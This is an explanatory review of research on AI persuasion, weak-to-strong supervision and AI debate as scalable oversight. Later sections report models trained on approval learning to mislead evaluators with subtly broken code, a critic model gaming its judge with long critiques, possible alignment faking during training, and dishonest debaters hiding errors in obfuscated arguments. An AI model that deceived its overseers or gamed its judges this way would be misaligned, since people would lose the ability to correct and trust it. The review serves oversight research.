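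AI systems can persuade people to act, although changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

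The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight ways to gain signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

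Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who had. For example, someone who already supports nuclear disarmament may need a reason to sign today rather than another argument for disarmament.

The AI's faster writing explains its lead in changing opinions better than it explains its lead in raising money. The fundraising contest with canvassers did not include an AI limited to human writing speed, so it can't show how much of Claude's success came from writing more. Claude also had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which differs from arguing about whether a cause is right.

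### Reach, trust and lasting effects

An AI system that is persuasive in experiments will have little influence if few people choose to talk to it. The participants in these studies were paid, and many would not otherwise have spent 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Suppose an AI conversation moves opinion by 13 points but only 1,000 people agree to have one, while an advertisement moves opinion by one point and reaches 100,000 people. The advertisement produces more than seven times as much total change.

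Many people consult AI systems about politics of their own accord. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, AISI found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, AISI found that researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge by about as much as searching the internet did. However, those chatbots were answering questions rather than arguing for a position.

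Distrust can reduce an AI's influence even when people fully understand it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, so such a warning is only a partial defence.

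All the conversations were in writing and between strangers. A canvasser on the doorstep can respond to a listener's expression, and a friend or family doctor already has the listener's trust. Speech would also remove much of the AI's speed advantage, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. How AI would compare with skilled people in those settings is unknown.

The effects also fade. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants in their first three experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

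The AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect over time as human persuaders did. If its long, fast replies had left people little time to think of objections, its effect should have faded faster, because earlier research suggests that opinions formed with less thought fade sooner. But the people studied mostly had one conversation on each issue, and someone who consults the same chatbot every day might hear its arguments again before the last effect has worn off.

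## Weak models supervising strong ones in training

The persuasion experiments measured how much AI systems can influence people, whereas in training, people try to change how a system behaves. Developers usually show people several answers from a model, ask which is best and train the model to give more answers like it. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't do reliably for a million lines of complicated code. It is hard to predict what a very capable model would learn from ratings that are often wrong.

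In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI studied this with existing models. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The large model had greater general ability because more computation went into its pretraining, the initial training on text. The largest model received about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

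### The experiment and its measure of success

One of the tasks was to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The researchers trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on questions with the true verdicts, then had it label new questions, on which it made many mistakes. They trained a large model, the strong student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, and its score is the ceiling for the student.

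They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student copies its supervisor, 1 if it does as well as it would have with the true labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

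PGR is a share of the gap, so it is a poor measure of how good the student is. Scores of 85% for the supervisor, 87.5% for the student and 90% for the ceiling also give a PGR of 0.5, although this student makes half as many mistakes as the one that scored 75%.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing that Burns and colleagues tried, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

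| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 0.2 even at very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rose |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more at small gaps | fell |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | roughly flat |

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. Widening the gap with a larger student raised PGR, but widening it with a smaller supervisor lowered PGR.

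In the chess puzzles, models had to find the best first move, and PGR fell when the supervisor was weaker or the student was stronger. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model with no training on puzzles. Burns and colleagues got better results on the puzzles by using a series of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one, which is a simple version of a chain of overseers. This method helped only slightly in early tests on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

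A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and developers use it to train the chatbot. Of the three kinds of task, predicting these preferences is the closest to supervising a real AI system. It also gave the worst results, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models without better methods.

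### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student has to learn from its supervisor which task to do, but it may already know how to do it. Suppose someone sorts 100 photographs into two piles, birds and other animals, and puts 20 of them in the wrong pile. A person who knows birds well will still quickly see what the piles are for and sort the next photograph correctly. A large language model may be in a similar position, because pretraining has already given it much of what it needs to tell right answers from wrong ones.

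Several results support this explanation. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly labelled examples as after full training on true labels. In reward modelling, when Burns and colleagues gave the student models extra training on the text of the conversations, without any ratings, PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

Later work removed the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on its own labels, chosen to be consistent with each other. On three tasks, including checking solutions to maths problems, this matched training on true labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists several other methods that have matched training on true labels without using any. If a model can do this well without a supervisor, a weak supervisor's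 labels probably add little knowledge, so they would be of little use on a task where the student lacks the knowledge.

The supervisor's errors must also be hard for the student to imitate. If a supervisor misjudges every question containing the word "not", its errors follow a simple rule that the student can learn along with the task. With unlimited labels and ordinary training, a student should eventually copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0.

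Burns and colleagues tested this by giving students labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students did far better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when they could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly. In the most extreme version, they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

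Without such help, large students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than small students did, although training pushed them all to agree. This may be why larger students had a higher PGR on the language tasks.

Even so, students picked up errors over time. In reward modelling, when the capability gap was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires the true labels.

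### The confidence loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how far its answers are from the labels. Burns and colleagues added a second part, which measures how far the student's answers are from its own firm verdicts:

loss = (1 − α) × distance from the supervisor's label + α × distance from the student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its estimated probability converted to a yes or no. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

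This has the same effect as training the student on a blend of the two predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, while the student leans towards "right", which is counted as 1. With α at 0.75, the student's target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Training now pushes the student towards "right", whereas the supervisor's label alone would have pushed it towards "wrong".

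On the language tasks, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. It helped little, and sometimes hurt slightly, when the gap was small. The method assumes that the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. If the student is wrong, the extra term makes it more confident in its mistake. The version in the study also relied on knowing that half the correct answers were "yes", which is practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

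### Using weak labels selectively

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to each question. If the estimate is above 0.8, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

They used the same 14-billion-parameter student under two supervisors: GPT-2, an old and much weaker model, and a newer model with 1.8 billion parameters. The three datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense questions about a passage (CosmosQA).

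| Dataset and supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective labels | Student's accuracy, selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 65% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 83% |
| SciQ, 1.8B | 84% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 91% |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 65% | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 69% |
| BoolQ, 1.8B | 79% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 83% |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 75% |
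| CosmosQA, 1.8B | 79% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 84% |

With ordinary training on SciQ and CosmosQA, the wider gap barely changed PGR. The student was still much less accurate under the weaker supervisor (78% instead of 88% on SciQ) because it recovered about the same share of a larger gap. A stable PGR therefore does not show that a wider gap is harmless.

With the confidence loss, one student did worse than its supervisor, on BoolQ with GPT-2. The capability gap there was wide, and Burns and colleagues had found the method most useful for wide gaps. Selective labels did best in all six cases, but the student has to learn when it knows an answer by training on another dataset that includes true answers. This skill transferred between kinds of questions in the tests, but it might not transfer to questions that no person can answer.

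### Contrastive training

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) trains the student on written answers rather than yes-or-no labels. A small model writes the answers, using two versions of itself, from before and after it was trained on which answers are better. The method favours words that this training made more likely. If training raised the probability of one word from 20% to 22% and of another from 5% to 15%, the method favours the second because its probability tripled, even though the first is still more likely. The small model's general weaknesses largely cancel out because both versions share them.

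In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters supervised a student with 7 billion. The student already followed instructions well, so bad training could make it worse. The scores are average win rates on two instruction-following tests.

| Training of the 7B student | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Copying the small model from before its preference training | 23.4% |
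| Copying the small model from after its preference training | 35.9% |
| Confidence loss | 25.3% |
| Contrastive method | 52.7% |

Copying a weaker model's answers either didn't help or did real damage, much as very weak supervision had in chess. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same problem and also avoids it by using the difference between two weak models. Copying may work better when the student needs a method more than answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), training a stronger model on long chains of reasoning from much weaker models substantially improved its reasoning.

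Contrastive training produced larger gains when the gap between supervisor and student was smaller. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. The study also reports that larger students gain more, based on a comparison in which a 3-billion-parameter supervisor improved a 7-billion-parameter student more than a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor improved a 3-billion-parameter one. However, the larger student also had the larger supervisor, so it is unclear which made the difference.

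### AI agents searching for better methods

The highest PGR so far came from research done by AI systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a test with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running Claude then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

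But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A server evaluated the agents' attempts, so they may have found methods that suited one dataset especially well. Burns and colleagues had guarded against this by setting aside their largest model and about half the language tasks while they developed their methods. A search like the agents' also requires true answers to score each attempt against, and nobody may have those answers for superhuman work.

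### Disagreement between student and supervisor

Several theories connect a student's improvement over its supervisor to how much the two disagree, which researchers call the misfit. In the simplest case, the student cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose those errors have two independent parts, of size 3 and 4, and the student can express only the first. Independent errors add as squares, so the supervisor's total squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. If the student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, it copies only the first part, and its squared error is 9. Its squared disagreement with the supervisor is 16, which equals the drop in error from 25 to 9.

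More generally, the theories give a limit of this form:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

The extra term ε matters because disagreeing with the supervisor does not by itself make a student better. A student that answers at random disagrees with its supervisor a great deal, but its ε is also large.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, work out when ε disappears. Roughly, this happens when the student gives the average answer of all the supervisors it might have had, without the quirks of its actual supervisor. They approximated this by averaging the labels of several supervisors trained on different data, which made their students' errors smaller. In a simplified mathematical model, they also show that a larger student is more likely to beat its supervisor, but its gain eventually levels off. Confident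 students also do better in their theory, which helps explain why the confidence loss can work.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove that a student can beat a supervisor of equal capacity if the number of labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels the student doesn't learn the task, and with too many it learns the supervisor's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find a similar effect of training time in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Their student corrected wrong labels early on, but long training brought its error back to nearly the supervisor's level.

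### Which supervisors help most

If students copy only some errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a simplified kind of student. For example, one supervisor might have an error of 1 in the part that the student can copy and 2 in the part it can't, while another has the reverse. Both have a total squared error of 5, but the first supervisor's student ends up with a squared error of 1 and the second's with 4. Even a far less accurate supervisor, with errors of 1 and 10, would produce a better student than the second one.

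The proof doesn't cover the full training of a large neural network, but Li and Cai cite experiments in which students gained more from supervisors whose strengths complemented their own, and the supervisors' accuracy didn't fully explain the difference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that such supervisors may become harder to find, because models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

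Narrowing the gap between supervisor and student makes the labels more accurate, but the two models may also share more blind spots, and a student is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made anyway. People might therefore be useful supervisors for AI systems even when they are less accurate than another AI, if their mistakes differ from the student's and are hard for it to copy.

### How well small models stand in for people

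That last condition may fail. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a very capable one should be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Small models' mistakes are rarer in that writing and probably harder to predict. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic. When they made imitation trivial, even the confidence loss reached an average PGR of only 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. It did still help on a few tasks. They suggest checking the analogy by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

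A second difference is that people had already written about many of the test questions. The student's pretraining data may have included the answers, or something close to them. No one has written down superhuman answers, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues reply with an experiment on images. The students had learned from unlabeled pictures, so they had never seen anyone sort pictures into the test categories. The supervisor, an old image model called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 0.58), and a more capable one reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 0.42). Students can therefore improve on their supervisors without having seen the answers. This is only a partial reply, because the categories were still ones people use. The chess ideas that AlphaZero developed without any human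 games are closer to the hard case.

The student might also have aims of its own, and to keep them it could give the expected answers during training and behave differently afterwards. A high PGR would then show that the student knows the right answers, but not that it will keep giving them. Burns and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They assume that a freshly pretrained model is highly capable but has no long-term goals, and so has no reason to deceive anyone. They list this among the assumptions that researchers need to test.

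They also hope to align a moderately superhuman model and have it do the research needed to align more capable ones, so people wouldn't need to supervise an AI system of unlimited ability. They suggest that the gap between supervisor and model might be, for example, a factor of 10,000 in effective computation, which is smaller than the widest gap in their experiments.

### Passing on a goal and checking the result

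Weak-to-strong training is a way for the weaker party to pass on a goal. It is a form of influence because the supervisor changes what the student does. Oversight also requires knowing whether the change was right, and the training doesn't provide that knowledge. Researchers can calculate PGR because they have the true labels, but a supervisor at the limit of its ability doesn't have them.

Suppose a supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, and its student disagrees with it on 35 of the 100. The student scores 75 if it is right on 25 of those 35, but only 45 if it is right on 10. Because there are 35 disagreements in both cases, the supervisor can't use that count to tell whether the student is more or less accurate than itself.

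Li and Cai prove a general version of this. They construct two situations with identical questions, supervisor labels and student answers. A given student does better than its supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, so no method that uses only this information can reliably tell the two apart. Some true labels can show which situation holds, and the number needed depends mainly on how clear the difference is rather than on the student's size. It may therefore be worth paying experts to check a small sample of a system's answers thoroughly, as long as they can check them at all.

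A supervisor could also look for warning signs in the strong model. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies cases where the strong model is confidently wrong about something in its supervisor's blind spot. In tests of four ways of training models on safety data, variation in the strong model's confidence seemed to be a useful early warning. The confidence loss might weaken that signal, because it trains the strong model to be confident whether or not it is right.

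## Weak judges facing strong advisers and debaters

When a stronger model disagrees with a weak supervisor, the supervisor can't tell which of them is wrong. Hearing the model's reasons might help, but it could also persuade the supervisor of a wrong answer. Researchers study this by giving a judge, either a person or a model, a question it can't reliably answer alone and one or two advisers who know more. A good judge accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, so these experiments test both influence and oversight.

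In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. At the time they had tried only a basic version with images of handwritten digits.

### How consultancy and debate work

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created a knowledge gap by letting only the advisers read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw just a question about the story and two possible answers. General knowledge was little help because the stories were fiction, and nearly all judges began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance.

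Suppose a pilot in the story stays behind on an abandoned moon, and the judge must decide whether she stayed to repair a beacon (the correct answer) or to avoid arrest.

In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. An adviser assigned to "arrest" might quote a line in which the pilot hides from an approaching ship. Software highlights exact quotations, so the judge knows the line is real. The judge can ask whether the story mentions a beacon, and the adviser can dodge the question. They continue until the judge decides.

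In debate, a second adviser defends the other answer and can quote a later line in which the pilot sees that the ship belongs to the police and runs out to ask for a spare part. The first quotation was real but misleading, and the judge learns this only because the second adviser had also read the story and had a reason to point it out.

Michael and colleagues scored judges by how much probability they gave the correct answer:

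score = log₂(probability of the correct answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Before any deduction for extra rounds, assigning 90% to the correct answer scores −0.15 and assigning it 10% scores −3.3, so a judge who feigns confidence risks a large penalty.

### The experiments with hidden stories

Michael and colleagues recruited most of their human advisers from New York University's debating team and also tested GPT-4 as an adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories, newer AI advisers, and both human and model judges.

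| Experiment | Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advisers | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advisers | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The first two figures for "no help" come from the judges' starting beliefs, not from a separate test.

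Human debates were also shorter than human consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed less of the story. In about half the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. The average score for human consultancy was −1.24, worse than an immediate 50:50 guess. Extra rounds account for at most 0.2 of that, so confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit of being right 74% of the time.

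Judges were more accurate with GPT-4 as a lone adviser than with a student debater, mainly because GPT-4 was less persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 did this, but only 60% of the time when a person did. This gives little reassurance about later models, which may argue for wrong answers more persuasively.

Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after the debates began, and their participants changed over time, so their comparison of the two is imperfect. Khan and colleagues found the same 10-point advantage for debate with different judges and advisers, which makes the result more credible.

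### Persuasive skill with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues also made their advisers more persuasive, mostly by having a model draft up to 32 arguments and a second model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. The second model had not read the story and didn't know which answer was right. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate.

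With a lone adviser who is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ × share of right advisers believed + ½ × share of wrong advisers rejected

If the judge believes 90% of the right advisers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, accuracy is 75%. If the advisers become more persuasive, and the judge believes 95% of the right ones but rejects only 35% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 65%. Advisers who always persuaded the judge would reduce it to 50%, which is no better than chance.

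Skill helps advisers who argue for incorrect answers more, because those who argue for correct answers have little room to improve. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for incorrect ones.

When two equally capable debaters both become more skilled, much of the gain cancels out. Suppose the debater with the correct answer leads by 100 Elo points and so wins about 64% of debates. If both debaters gain 300 points, the lead is still 100 and the judge is still right about 64% of the time. The judge becomes more accurate only if the extra skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

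Khan and colleagues found this. It is probably because the story supports the honest debater, so a more skilful search finds more evidence for the truth and more lines that expose a misleading quotation. If the lead grew to 200 points, the judge would be right 76% of the time.

The debaters' skills cancel out only if they are well matched. If the dishonest debater were 200 points more skilful, that would outweigh the honest debater's 100-point advantage from arguing for the truth, and the judge would be right only 36% of the time.

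Debate also depends on evidence the judge can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations, model judges became less accurate, because a dishonest debater could invent events. Model judges were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments, which suggests that the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

### When the judge has all the evidence

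Hiding a story from the judge creates an unusual kind of gap, because a judge who could read it might need no adviser. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested models as judges on nine tasks. In three tasks, only the advisers could read an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advisers saw, and the gap was in ability.

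Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every kind of task. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent:

| What the judge lacked | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| The article | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Ability, with text questions | Slightly better for one judge, no clear difference for another, worse for the weakest |
| Nothing, because the judge was the same model as the debaters | Worse on text questions |

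On tasks that came with an article, letting the judge read it worked best. Debate seems to help more when a judge lacks information than when it lacks ability. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because it makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, which nobody would normally ask an adviser to do. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested advisers that argued for the answer they chose themselves. On text questions with no hidden article, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed would also score 84% but catch none of the adviser's mistakes.

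A lone adviser convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat less likely to accept right ones.

A lone adviser can still be useful. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people without it.

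### Judges who check and judges who listen

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer by letting both models argue for what they believed. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

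| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over one adviser (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

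Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict whether debate helps, since it was about nine percentage points in both the third and fourth pairs, and debate helped only one of them.

For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that one case. A judge gains little from merely noting that the critic disagrees. Where debate worked, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. These conditions are only a reasonable hypothesis, since the evidence covers just five pairs.

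### Training systems to win the judge's approval

The advisers in these experiments did not learn from the judges' verdicts. When developers train a system on such verdicts, it can learn whatever wins approval, including tricks that work on that particular judge.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that training on human approval made models' wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making the models right more often. On programming tasks, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. These programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and someone looking only at the approval scores would have thought the models were improving.

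*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

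With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, so developers would depend less on stopping at the right moment.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for explanations that might have helped. So even with an opponent, someone still has to notice a judge's weaknesses and write rules against exploiting them.

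### Human judges and current models

The newest test with people is less dramatic than the ones with hidden stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advisers. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, so the advisers often had to correct a belief rather than supply missing information.

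| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. But the percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 judges and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, a 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

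The debate group's accuracy also happened to start below 50%. If the judges had simply guessed again at random, their accuracy would have tended to rise back towards 50%, which could explain up to half of the gain. Of the 92 judges, 53 finished with the right answer, and random guessing would produce at least that many right answers about 9% of the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes 448 debate sessions about COVID-19 with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who remained wrong, consultancies raised confidence about twice as much as debates did.

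Debate therefore seems to help people judging current models more than a lone adviser does. Its benefit over no help is less certain and probably smaller than the 28 points that Khan and colleagues found.

Results with model judges were mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Most models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

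Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. The human results don't fit this pattern well, because people presumably faced the widest gap and still benefited. People and small models may differ more in how they handle arguments than in how far they are behind the debaters.

### When both debaters are wrong

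Debate can expose a mistake only if at least one debater can see it. Most of these experiments guaranteed that one of the two answers was true and that someone would defend it. On an unsolved question, both answers might be false, and two copies of the same model might miss the same flaw.

The judge may also miss an error. Research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that this bias is stronger in small judges. The bias will matter more if models' mistakes keep becoming more similar.

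Discussion between models can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three models answered questions and then discussed them. Discussion improved little on a simple vote but increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) attributes 65 of 100 failures in such discussions to models reinforcing one another's false assumptions.

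Those models were trying to reach an answer together, whereas a debater who wins by finding faults has more reason to look for them. Even cooperative discussion can do more good than harm. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), discussions among three copies of one model corrected 804 wrong majorities and overturned 251 right ones. But incentives don't help when neither side can find the flaw.

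In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that human juries could reduce this risk if the jurors make different mistakes. A jury can make the error worse if the jurors share a bias.

Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern in panels of seven models, where they planted a true belief in some judges and a false one in the others. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a true belief about twice as often as a false one (16.5% compared with 8.6%). In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a false belief more often than a true one (27.8% compared with 11.1%). The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference.

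### True claims that are hard to defend

Irving and colleagues' hope that lies are harder to tell than to expose may also fail. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. The honest debater can insist that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this complaint, they will reject true conclusions that are hard to verify, but ignoring it lets well-hidden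 mistakes through.

A true claim can also require an argument too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short way to confirm an answer for itself, while an argument simple enough for a person to judge would take far too many steps. The debaters can split the claim into smaller claims and let the judge examine only the disputed part. But the dishonest side can split its claim so that nobody knows which part is false.

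Irving and colleagues' original debate proposal assumed that the honest debater could carry out a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, a polynomial number might be 50², or 2,500 steps, while an exponential one might be 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Elasky and colleagues describe a later version, prover-estimator debate, as an attempt to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments in particular.

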